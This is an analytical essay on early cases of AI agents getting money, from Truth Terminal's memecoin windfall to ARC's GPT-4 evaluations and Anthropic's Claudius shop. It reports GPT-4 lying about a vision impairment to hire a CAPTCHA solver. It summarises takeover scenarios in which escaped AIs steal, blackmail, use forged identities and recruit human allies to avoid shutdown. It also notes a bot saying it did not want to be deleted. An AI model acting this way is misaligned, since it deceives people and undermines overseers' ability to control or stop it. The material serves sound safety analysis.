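# Early episodes of AI agents earning, receiving and holding money, 2023 to 2026

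## What it means for an AI agent to earn, receive or hold money

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by posting on social media, ordering stock, paying a bill or placing a trade. Since 2023 people have given such agents access to money. Admirers have sent them cryptocurrency, companies have let them run shops and vending machines, and researchers have assigned them freelance work or given them trading accounts. Some of the reported sums are large. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that one agent, Truth Terminal, promoted a joke cryptocurrency in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million.

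Such sentences are hard to assess because "its wallet" and "worth" can each mean several things. The larger question is how easily an AI can acquire capital (money or assets it can spend on further aims) and at what point something stops it.

### Agents, operators and wallets

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called scaffolding, which runs the model in a loop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a common form of this loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes the action to take next. The scaffolding carries out that action, for instance by running a command or clicking a link, then adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next action.

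An agent's operator is the person or company that runs its loop, pays its bills and can switch it off. Ordinary agents depend on their operators for nearly everything. As *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out, the operator supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by stopping a process or revoking a password.

Software cannot easily open a bank account, because banks are legally required to verify a customer's identity (a check often called KYC, for "know your customer") and a program has no identity documents. Even after an account is opened, the bank keeps control over it. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint, because conventional money generally has to sit with an institution, and that institution or the government that oversees it can watch a payment, halt it or freeze the account.

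Cryptocurrency balances, by contrast, are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each balance belongs to an address, which is a string of characters with no name attached. A wallet is software that controls the balance at an address through a secret number, the private key. A program can create a new address without anyone's approval by picking a very large random number as the key and computing the address from it. To make a payment, the wallet uses the key to sign a message such as "move five units from this address to that one", and the computers on the network check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is sufficient. They don't check whether the signer is a person, a company or a script, so any of these can spend the money if they have the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability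 to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that are directly relevant to AI.

The same list includes irreversibility. No bank can claw back an agent's money, or recover it if the agent sends it to the wrong address or a thief copies the key.

Identity checks still apply at the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into dollars and at the firms that look after customers' private keys. Issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also block or freeze particular holdings. Marino and Juels think an agent could often get around these controls, for example by using lax exchanges. An agent may also need dollars less than a person does. Qu and colleagues list services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and payment firms have begun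 to build products for agents.

### Receiving, earning and holding

"The AI made money" can describe at least three different events.

An agent receives money when somebody gives it some. If the agent provides no goods or work in return, the money is a windfall and is mainly evidence about the giver. People may donate because they find the agent funny, or because they hope it will mention a token they own.

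An agent earns money when somebody pays for goods or work. This is better evidence of ability, since a customer wants something in return and can usually go elsewhere. (Trading profits fit neither word well. They are a return on capital that somebody else has usually put up, and a few good weeks may be luck.)

Holding money means having custody of it, which is actual control over the funds, regardless of whose name is on them. For cryptocurrency, the practical test is who can access the private key. If the key is stored in a file on a server that the operator rents, the agent can sign payments, but the operator can also copy the key and empty the wallet, or turn off the server. At most, the agent and the operator share custody, and only the operator can end that arrangement.

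An AI agent does not always earn, receive and hold the same money. An agent that runs a shop may earn money every day but hold none, because the takings go into a company's bank account. Another may hold donated tokens worth a large sum without ever having sold anything. If admirers send gifts to an address that bears the agent's name but a human keeps the only key, it is doubtful that the agent has received them.

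### What a reported sum is worth

Two further confusions concern the amounts, and an invented example shows both.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for small shops and has a gross income of $400 in one month. The calls to the language model cost $150, the server costs $20, and the freelance platform keeps $60, which leaves $170. The operator also spends ten hours opening accounts, calming an unhappy client and restarting the agent when it gets stuck. If the operator's time is counted as a cost at $25 an hour, or $250 in total, net earnings (income minus all costs) fall from $170 to minus $80.

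Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for an agent as

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are those of model calls, outside tools and services, servers, payment fees, and failed attempts. The formula has no term for human labour. That is consistent on their part, since they are defining an agent that runs without human help. For an agent with a person behind it the term has to go back in, and it can easily be the largest.

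Notional earnings are the price of tasks that an agent completed but nobody paid for. For example, if an agent completes a test that researchers priced at $400 because human writers charge that much for the same work, its notional earnings are $400. Such figures measure the agent's skill at the work, but not its ability to find a client, agree a price and get paid.

Suppose an admirer launches a memecoin in the agent's honour. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend, with no business behind it. This one has one billion tokens, and the admirer sends the agent 50 million. The last buyer paid one cent per token. Market capitalisation is the last price times the number of tokens, so the coin's is $10 million, and a reporter could write that the agent owns $500,000.

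The amount the agent could withdraw depends on how much its sale lowers the price. Small tokens often trade against a pool of tokens and dollars (in practice stablecoins), from which a program buys and sells automatically. A common rule is that the number of tokens in the pool times the number of dollars must stay the same after each trade. Suppose the pool contains 10 million tokens and $100,000, so the price is one cent. If the agent sells one million tokens, it gets about $9,090, close to the $10,000 that the price implies. If it sells all 50 million, the pool ends up with 60 million tokens, six times as many as before, so its dollars must fall to a sixth, about $16,700. The agent receives about $83,300. The price has dropped by 97%, and the market capitalisation is now about $278,000.

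So the $500,000 on paper was worth $83,300 in cash, and all the holders together could never have taken out the $10 million. The reported value of a token holding means little without liquidity, which is how much of an asset a holder can sell before the sale itself pushes the price down.

### Five questions

Any claim that an AI made money therefore needs answers to five questions.

1. Who took the decisive steps? Somebody chose the product, opened the accounts, found the buyers and fixed what broke. It may have been the agent, the operator or an enthusiastic stranger.
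2. Where did the money come from? A customer, a donor, a speculator and the operator's own research budget are very different sources.
3. What was left after costs, with the labour of human helpers among them?
4. Who could spend it?
5. Could it be done again, by the same agent next month or by another one without the publicity?

The first is often the hardest for outsiders to settle, because an operator's instructions and repairs are usually private even when the agent's posts and payments are public.

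### The tests of 2023 and after

AI safety researchers took up the subject before there were many cases to study, because money helps with almost any goal. An AI system can use it to buy computing power to run more copies of itself, to hire people for work that software cannot do, and to gain influence through advertising or direct payments. Marino and Juels repeat the standard inference that a system whose goals have gone wrong may seek money without being told to, as a step towards something else.

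Qu and colleagues add that an agent paying its own bills can keep running after its operator loses interest. But they note that as long as it depends on one server or one account, whoever controls that server or account can shut it down, no matter how much money it has.

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how ARC placed the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether this program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust if it ran on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model provider. They found the model "ineffective" at replicating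 itself and acquiring resources.

The result is tentative because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version.

During these tests, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The episode became far better known than the tests' result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) takes it as proof that GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation, though the paper also mentions heavy human scaffolding.

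The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers did for the model. They supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. The model had no working browser, so a researcher clicked and typed on its instructions. When the model got stuck at a login page, the researcher replaced its next thought with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model itself wrote the messages to the worker, including a lie. It gave the worker five stars and added a 10% tip to a bill of $28.64. By the time it went back to enter the solution, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run.

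Judged by the five questions, this is a weak case of an AI having money, because the funds belonged to the researchers, a human took some of the decisive steps, and the agent earned nothing. It does show an agent with a payment card buying human labour, which is part of why people care whether agents have money.

In the stricter follow-up study by Kinniment and colleagues, overseers overrode the models' refusals and fixed faulty tools but did not help agents that were stuck. The study's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability of a system to keep itself going and spread in the wild, begins with making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime". Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each attempted twelve tasks. All four found a password in a file system, and two made a phone call through an online service, but none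 completed any of the harder tasks.

One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments, and all four agents failed it. Three could not get their commands or programs to work. The fourth created a wallet but got stuck in a loop trying to find out how to access the credentials. People could have sent money to that wallet, but the agent could not have spent it.

None of the twelve tasks required an agent to earn anything. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than surviving in the wild, and reasoned that agents which failed them were far from being able to survive there. That seems fair for the models of 2023, but it means they inferred that the agents couldn't earn money, rather than testing it. The tests also measured the agents' ability rather than their inclination, as the standard prompt for one of the agents gave it the ultimate goal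 "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible".

Later models eventually did better. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a 0% success rate over 100 trials on tasks of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period and uses a suite of 20 evaluations, with tasks that include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power. On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The tasks are simplified, however, and the Institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

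In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found only two studies of autonomous replication to assess. One provided weak evidence for the capability and the other weak evidence against it, and they rated the evidence "Speculative". Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may lag behind the newest models.

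## Three views of what the episodes show

Controlled tests have settled little, so much of the argument about AI and money relies on public events, and people draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In October 2024 the agent Truth Terminal became a millionaire on paper. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) described an "autonomous chatbot" that had received a $50,000 Bitcoin grant from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (Protos, 2024), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, called the popular version of the story fake news and said that Andreessen had invested in a human.

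Most interpretations of these episodes take one of three views. The easy-money view is that a capable AI can get capital without much trouble, and that the early episodes are a first sign of this. The human-hands view is that people made the money, with an AI as the attraction. The moving-limits view is that agents earn little because they make too many mistakes and because banks, platforms and hosting companies restrict them, but that both limits are loosening. A person can combine these views, for instance by crediting people for the money made in 2024 while still expecting AIs to earn plenty by 2030.

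### Easy money for a capable AI

The general argument predates the episodes and doesn't depend on them. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system far more intelligent than any human. According to Holden Karnofsky's summary in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, such a system could, among other things, quickly generate vast wealth for itself or its human allies.

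Karnofsky thinks that the conclusion holds even for AI that is no smarter than people. Suppose a company trains a system that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers used for training could then run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates that they could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, assuming the system arrives around 2036. Each copy might have the skills of a scientist, a software engineer or a quantitative trader (someone who trades using mathematical models). The copies could spend their income on hardware to run more copies. He finds it "quite possible for them to amass huge amounts of resources quickly".

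Karnofsky expects AIs to guard against people switching off their servers by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

This argument depends largely on its starting point, an AI that already matches human professionals across the board. A 2025 agent that can't run a small shop is therefore no evidence against the argument. The early episodes bear on the narrower question of whether money starts to flow to AIs well before they reach that level.

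*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses Truth Terminal in roughly this way. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Part of it is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, which steals a copy of itself from its developer and then needs money to rent chips. Sable could take cryptocurrency from badly defended exchanges, blackmail people, or do honest remote work under a stolen or forged taxpayer identity. The book doesn't specify which: "One of these plans works; it doesn't matter which."

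Later in the story, copies of Sable look for a person who will open a social media account and put an AI in charge of it. Sable expects to become more popular than Truth Terminal without much difficulty. A footnote tells readers that every dated event in the story really happened, so Truth Terminal enters as a precedent. (The book puts its rise in 2023. Protos reports that the account began posting in June 2024.)

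The page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* in the book's online supplement says an AI could get outside help by paying, blackmailing or tricking users, or, most simply, by "just asking". It compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Another page, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, explains that the story was meant to show how many options an escaped AI would have.

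The case depends more on the number of routes than on any single one. If ten routes each had a one-in-five chance of working and failed independently, at least one would work about 89% of the time. But the routes share obstacles. Drawing a salary and opening an exchange account both require an identity that passes a check, and nearly every route requires an agent that can stay on task for weeks. If one obstacle blocks all ten routes, having ten is not much better than having one. Much of the disagreement between the easy-money and moving-limits views is about how likely the routes are to fail together.

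### Are the early cases a lower bound?

Put as an explicit argument, the appeal to Truth Terminal goes like this.

1. Truth Terminal was a weak system by later standards. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, describes it as a version of the freely available model Llama 70B, with extra training on its creator's conversations with another chatbot. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, puts the training data at just 500 megabytes.
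2. It attracted $50,000 in Bitcoin and tokens worth over a million dollars on paper, mostly by being entertaining and by replying with a wallet address when someone offered it tokens.
3. More capable systems can do whatever Truth Terminal did, and other things besides.
4. Therefore those sums are a lower bound on what a capable AI could obtain.

This argument is somewhat persuasive. If poor planning and skill at crude jokes were enough to bring in money, better planning seems unlikely to bring in less.

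Still, it is doubtful that a more capable AI would receive at least as much money in gifts. Donors and speculators were paying for something they had not seen before, and a better model would no longer be the first of its kind. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this, writing that it might be "a little harder to get handed millions of dollars these days".

A more serious weakness is selection, because only the successes became famous. Suppose 5,000 people each give a chatbot a social media account and a wallet, and each chatbot has one chance in a thousand of a million-dollar windfall. The probability that at least one gets it is over 99%, so newspapers would almost certainly have a millionaire AI to write about. Yet the expected windfall per chatbot would be $1,000, and nearly all of them would get nothing. One famous case is compatible with odds this poor or with far better ones, and somebody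 would have to count the failed attempts to tell which. Lazar mentions one failure from the same circle, a coin in honour of another AI account, Fi, that appeared shortly before Truth Terminal's fortune and did not take off.

Selection may also hide successes. Agents that depend on publicity become famous, while an operator whose agent earned a steady income from routine copywriting would have a reason to keep quiet, since competitors could copy the method. The public record could therefore overstate windfalls and understate ordinary earnings. It is hard to say how much ordinary income goes unreported, though operators who sell agent software, at least, have a strong reason to announce that their agents make money.

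The episodes still show that money on this scale can reach a wallet bearing an AI's name without the sale of any product, but the next agent may receive less.

### People made the money

Protos argues that Truth Terminal was in human hands. Andy Ayrey, who built the bot, personally controls it, edits its code and could end it at any moment. He has said that it often relies on human discretion, and that neither he nor the bot created the memecoin that made it rich. As the owner of the assets, he would also bear the legal duties that come with promoting them. Protos concludes that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story of an independent machine for fun.

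The claim about Ayrey's control is well supported, since it comes largely from Ayrey himself. The claim about what Andreessen knew is an inference, and Protos quotes no statement from him to support it. The inference is still reasonable, because The Information also described the gift as an apparent attempt to help fund Ayrey's project, and a professional investor is unlikely to have thought that a chatbot had opened its own account.

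On this view, the episode has more to do with cryptocurrency than with AI. Traders were already turning passing jokes into coins and sending some of the coins to whoever might draw attention to them. Dogecoin, which was based on a joke about a dog, reached a valuation of billions of dollars, so a coin's high valuation is not evidence that its subject is good at raising money.

Allen and colleagues make a more general version of the argument. They list the idea that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception in their field, and they think it confuses two kinds of autonomy. They define intelligence autonomy as acting on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy as resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy,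 because an administrator can turn off the server.

A wallet adds to neither. It provides automation, letting the agent pay and trade without a person approving each transaction. Agents don't need a blockchain even for this, since they have used conventional financial systems in the same way. Elsewhere in the survey, Allen and colleagues still warn that combining agents with decentralised systems could produce agents that nobody can stop.

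The human-hands view combines two claims, that people controlled the money and that people caused it to arrive. Protos and Allen and colleagues have good evidence for the first, but it doesn't establish the second. A film studio controls a film's takings even though the actors helped earn them. According to The Information, Truth Terminal began promoting the memecoin without any prompting from Ayrey. If so, the bot played some part in the coin's rise, however little control it had over the proceeds.

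Karnofsky's scenario also gives a reason not to take much comfort from human control. In it, the AIs protect their property by keeping it officially in human ownership all along. Lazar takes a position in between. He agrees that Truth Terminal was far from acting wholly on its own, and calls Ayrey the agent's agent, who consulted the bot and then acted for it. But he regards the case as a "harbinger" of an economy that includes AI agents.

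A human intermediary acts as a safeguard only if that person would refuse the AI something. If Ayrey spends the money on his own projects, or vetoes the bot's wishes when they seem foolish, the human-hands view is accurate. It would be much less accurate if an operator carried out whatever an AI proposed, to his own detriment. An outsider who saw only the payments could not tell which was happening.

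### Limits that move

The moving-limits view is easiest to find among people who have given an agent a job and watched it go wrong. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the nickname Claudius. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business to test whether models could work for days or weeks without human intervention. The shop was meant to show how the simulation carried over to the physical world.

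The shop did not make money, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". But it saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of the failures. For some, Claudius needed better search tools, a system for keeping track of customers, and prompts that made it reflect on how the business was doing. Others would take further training, such as rewarding it for sound business decisions. Anthropic also expected general progress in models to help.

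Anthropic speculated that Claudius gave in to requests for discounts because its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant. If so, part of the shortfall came from its training rather than a lack of intelligence, and different training could presumably remove it. This is especially relevant to how soon agents might overcome such limits.

Anthropic added that an AI manager does not have to be perfect to be adopted, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. It concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". Anthropic sells Claude, so it may be inclined to be optimistic about the next version. The first phase of the experiment is evidence of the failures, but the claim that the proposed remedies would work was still a forecast. Andon Labs went on to test it by giving Claudius more advanced tools.

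Qu and colleagues are more cautious about the remedies, though they too regard self-supporting agents as a near-term possibility. They stress that errors build up over long jobs. An agent often works from its own earlier output, so a small mistake at the start can spoil everything that follows.

A small gain in reliability can turn an agent that clients wouldn't rehire into one worth paying. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any wrong step ruins it, and the agent never corrects its errors. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job correctly in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative. The large effect of small gains is perhaps the best reason to take the word "moving" seriously. It also means that evidence of incompetence goes out of date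 quickly, including the 2.5% success rate on freelance projects that Qu and colleagues cite.

They think, however, that the remaining barriers "are not resolved by scaling alone", because agents also lack reliable feedback from the world on the quality of their work, and tend to break things that used to work when they modify themselves. Anthropic also thinks the limits are moving, but it counts general improvements in model intelligence among the straightforward solutions.

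Access to institutions is a separate limit. Qu and colleagues set out four levels of independence, each of which removes one obstacle:

- At level 1 the agent depends on its operator, as ordinary agents do.
- At level 2 the agent covers its own costs, but still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires proof of identity.
- At level 3 it can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and the group persists if new copies appear faster than others can take them down.
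- At level 4 it can also revise its own methods when platforms change their rules or an opportunity dries up.

Earning money takes an agent only from level 1 to level 2. To go higher, it has to pay for servers through accounts that it can open and keep.

Lazar doubts that institutions can maintain these barriers for long. Identifying AI activity is difficult, and what he calls "canny agents (with canny human proxies)" could get around limits on the speed or timing of transactions. Institutions might also choose to drop some barriers because serving agents is profitable. That would help lawful agents most, since a company that offers accounts to agents can still demand to know who is responsible for them.

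The moving-limits view also has a weakness, since almost any result fits it. Its supporters can take an agent's failure as confirmation of the limits and a success as a sign that the limits have moved. To be worth much, the view has to include a prediction of which limit will move and what will move it. Anthropic's version comes close, because it implies that better tools and a newer model should make a losing shop profitable without more human help.

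### Where the views part

The writers above seldom made predictions about particular kinds of income, but their arguments imply different ones, which are listed in the table.

| Question | Easy money | Human hands | Moving limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose doing was the money? | The agent's; other helpers could have taken the place of the ones it had | The operator's and the promoters'; without them there is no money | Both contribute, and the agent's share grows with better models |
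| Do windfalls repeat? | Yes, and better models attract more | Only while the novelty and the speculative market last | Windfalls say little; regular income is the thing to watch |
| Can agents sell work to clients? | Yes, under a false identity if need be | Only if a person finds the client and repairs the work | Short jobs first, longer ones as reliability improves |
| Can they find customers and cover their own costs? | Yes, because running costs are low | Mostly by drawing on the operator's existing audience | Rarely at first, because finding buyers takes long, open-ended work |
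| Can they run a business at a profit? | Yes, once they can do ordinary office work | The profit vanishes when human labour counts as a cost | Losses at first, then profits with better tools and newer models |
| Can they make capital grow? | Yes, by skilled trading on a large scale | Gains come from luck or from the operator's strategy | Not reliably until agents are better than professional traders |
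| Can they keep and spend the proceeds? | Yes, through wallets and human allies | No, because the operator can take the money or stop the agent | In part; hosts and identity checks remain in the way |

The same observation can fit more than one view. A shop losing money in 2025 is expected under both the human-hands and moving-limits views, and it doesn't contradict an easy-money view about more capable systems. Trends are more informative. If the same shop becomes profitable when a new model takes over and the people around it do no extra work, the human-hands view can't easily explain the change. If results hardly change over several generations of models, the limits are not moving, or at least not the ones that matter for business.

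A second useful comparison is between customers who know they are dealing with an AI and customers who don't. People may buy from an AI, or donate to one, because the idea amuses them. Such demand is likely to shrink as AI sellers become common. Income from buyers who neither know nor care who did the work is much better evidence that agents can earn. That income would be especially hard to reconcile with the human-hands view if the agent also found the buyers by itself.

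The easy-money view is the hardest to test, because its best arguments concern systems that did not exist when most of the episodes took place. It would still be weakened if many well-equipped attempts with strong models earned very little, since that would suggest that the routes to money do fail together.

Getting money and keeping it are separate questions, and someone could accept the easy-money view about only one of them. Custody also depends on what operators want. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent shares a wallet with its developer, or keeps its own and passes on part of its surplus as a kind of tax. Because developers profit from these arrangements, Qu and colleagues expect them to come before fully independent wallets. If they are right, a shortage of agents with sole control of their funds may reflect what developers choose to build more than what is technically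 possible.

### Yardsticks for the sums

Whether $50,000 is a lot of capital depends on what the money is needed for. Useful comparisons include the cost of running an agent for a month, a skilled worker's annual pay, and the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about one dollar an hour, which the company MiniMax reported for its model M2.5 under certain configurations. At that rate, thirty days of continuous running would cost $720. The figure is the developer's own and probably near the bottom of the range, since Qu and colleagues also warn that elaborate agent frameworks can be very costly to run. At ten times the rate, the month would cost $7,200.

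The other two figures are round assumptions: $100,000 for a year of skilled work in a rich country, and $100 million for training a frontier model. The training figure may well be too low for the newest models, but the amounts are so far apart that even large errors would not change their ranking.

Andreessen's $50,000 gift would keep an agent running for more than five and a half years at a dollar an hour. It would cover half a year of the skilled worker's pay, or one two-thousandth of the training run needed to build a successor. People who disagree about whether an AI has obtained "significant" capital may therefore be thinking of different purchases.

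In Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, the escaped AI uses 2,000 specialised chips on a cloud server. If renting one chip costs two dollars an hour (again an assumption), the cluster costs $96,000 a day. Andreessen's gift would pay for about twelve and a half hours. If Truth Terminal could have sold its tokens at the quoted price, the resulting million dollars would last about ten days. A windfall of that size would not sustain the kind of AI that the easy-money view is ultimately about, though it might pay for the first steps of a plan to get more.

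The small sums could add up to the large ones if an agent were copied many times. An agent that earned a skilled worker's $100,000 a year and cost $8,760 to run would have about $91,000 left over. About 1,100 such agents could together pay for the training run in a year. This is Karnofsky's argument on a small scale, and the agents would only need to be good at an ordinary job.

It does need 1,100 sets of accounts that pass identity checks, and enough clients to keep all the agents busy at the old price. As agents multiply, the price of their work should fall, possibly towards what it costs to run them. Most of the surplus would then go to the clients. Windfalls would scale even less well, because a thousand copies of Truth Terminal would compete for the attention of much the same admirers, who would have little reason to make each copy a millionaire.

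## Truth Terminal: whether the bot or the people around it made the money

Truth Terminal's contribution to its fortune was the jokes it wrote. A venture capitalist sent it bitcoin, strangers sent it tokens, and the people looking after the tokens eventually sold a large batch of them. People also opened the wallets, so the dispute is mostly about how much the jokes mattered and how much of them was the bot's own work.

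### An accident in training

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In early 2024 he began talking to Claude Opus, then a new model from Anthropic, and found he could get it to stop talking like an assistant. According to Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him, he would bring up a subject such as consciousness and gently push further, and the replies grew stranger. To free up his evenings, he set two copies of the model talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

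In one of about 9,000 conversations, the two copies invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene shock picture from the early internet. Ayrey thought the idea might catch on and wrote a paper, which he later called "a shitpost of a research paper" in a post reproduced by the cryptocurrency encyclopedia IQ.wiki.

Next Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude in his place. He trained a Llama model on his own chats, but a mistake in his code gave far too much weight to exchanges in which he had made Claude refuse, so most of the training data showed him at his most provocative. The resulting model was crude, funny and preoccupied with goatse. It also wrote that it did not want to be deleted.

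The character that later attracted the money resulted partly from a bug. Ayrey had not designed it to raise funds, and the model had not learned that crude jokes would bring in money.

Ayrey then gave the model an account on X so it could plead its case publicly. Pirate Wires dates this to July 2024, but Protos gives June, which fits better with a payment that arrived on 9 July.

Ayrey had a larger part in the posts than the phrase "autonomous chatbot" suggests. A language model can continue a text from any point in several different ways, called branches. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, finds the salient parts and steers towards novelty. *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline on the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, similarly reports that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them.

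Such choices add up. If the model offers four continuations at each step and Ayrey picks one ten times in a row, he has selected one of 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible paths without writing a word. His taste shapes the public character a good deal if the candidates differ a lot, but hardly at all if they are nearly alike. An outsider would need to see the rejected candidates to know how much they differed.

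Ayrey also told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". His post on IQ.wiki describes a misaligned language model persuading a human to set up an X account and build tools for it. But he said in a podcast interview that he had decided to play a gullible researcher manipulated by a language model, so his being persuaded is weak evidence that the bot was persuasive. Still, the account and the tools were real, and the bot would not have had them if Ayrey had found it dull.

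### Andreessen's $50,000

The Information reported that Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers at first. Marc Andreessen was one of them, and the account reached 8,000 followers within its first week.

In ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an edited written version of an episode of his firm's podcast from that October, Andreessen recalls suspecting that Ayrey was a comedian writing the jokes himself. The two exchanged private messages, and Ayrey sent him long records of the bot's conversations, which convinced him that the model really did write like that.

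The bot and Andreessen negotiated in public on X. The bot listed its needs as a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Andreessen offered an unconditional research grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot accepted on the understanding that making money would not distract it from its core goals of fart jokes, poetry and thinking about goatse. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists a token launch among the projects the grant was to support, so the idea of a coin already existed in July.

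Truth Terminal wrote as though it had a Bitcoin wallet, but it had none, and the first address it gave for Andreessen's money was reportedly made up, a typical language-model error. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum, a few characters computed from the rest, so wallet software rejects nearly all made-up addresses. If one happened to pass, nobody would have the private key, and any bitcoin Andreessen sent there would be lost.

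People solved the problem within days. Conor Grogan, an employee of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to help generate a secure wallet. According to Andreessen, Ayrey set one up and gave the bot access to it. Ayrey later confirmed that the grant had arrived. The bot had written about an "exocortex", an external brain connected to the internet that would carry out tasks for it, and by then Ayrey was building it one part at a time.

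On the podcast, Andreessen confirmed Protos's inference that he knew he was paying a man. He had bargained with the bot, but said the transfer was in practice equivalent to sending the money to Ayrey. He added that his firm already made small research grants to people who experiment with language models, so the $50,000 could be described as an ordinary grant to a hobbyist. It is less clear that Ayrey would have got it without the bot, since Andreessen wrote to him only because of its posts.

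The model could write captions for pictures but could not make the pictures. For its first purchase, according to Andreessen, it agreed to pay Ayrey $1,000 of the grant to connect it to an image generator. Ayrey did the work, received the fee and also ran the bot. The deal is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can buy things on sensible terms, although the bot did get a tool it had asked for.

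### An anonymous coin and an approved endorsement

During the summer the bot kept writing about issuing a token or a series of digital collectibles. Andreessen explained that it could do neither because its only financial tool was a Bitcoin wallet.

On the evening of 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted that it would keep writing about an imaginary species, Goatseus Maximus, until the species came into existence. About an hour later, an X user pointed the bot to a new memecoin of that name, GOAT for short. Somebody had created the coin on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue one in a few clicks. Horowitz and Andreessen attribute it to an anonymous developer, as does The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*.

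About two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot on X whether it endorsed the coin and would buy some. Twelve minutes later, the bot's account replied that it endorsed the coin.

This exchange is hard to reconcile with The Information's report that the bot began promoting the coin without any prompting from Ayrey. Perhaps "prompting" there means telling the bot what to answer, which he doesn't seem to have done. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", but its timeline noted that Ayrey approved the posts.

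Before approving the endorsement, Ayrey had the model answer several times from the same starting point. This repeated sampling makes the endorsement more credible only if he used it to test whether the model endorsed the coin consistently, rather than to search for the answer he wanted. Suppose the model would endorse the coin only 10% of the time. If Ayrey drew 20 samples and went with the majority, he would almost certainly have ended up with no endorsement. If he kept the most favourable of the 20, he would have had about an 88% chance of finding an endorsement to post.

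My guess would be an unfair way to settle this, but the model's training gives some help.

Truth Terminal was trained on goatse jokes, so it was always likely to approve when asked whether it liked a goatse coin. Its answer was probably genuine, in that Ayrey did not need to force it, but it was hardly an investment decision.

*Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by Arkham, a company that tracks cryptocurrency wallets, reports that GOAT's market capitalisation was above $300 million six days after the launch. Pirate Wires reports that it later peaked at $1.3 billion.

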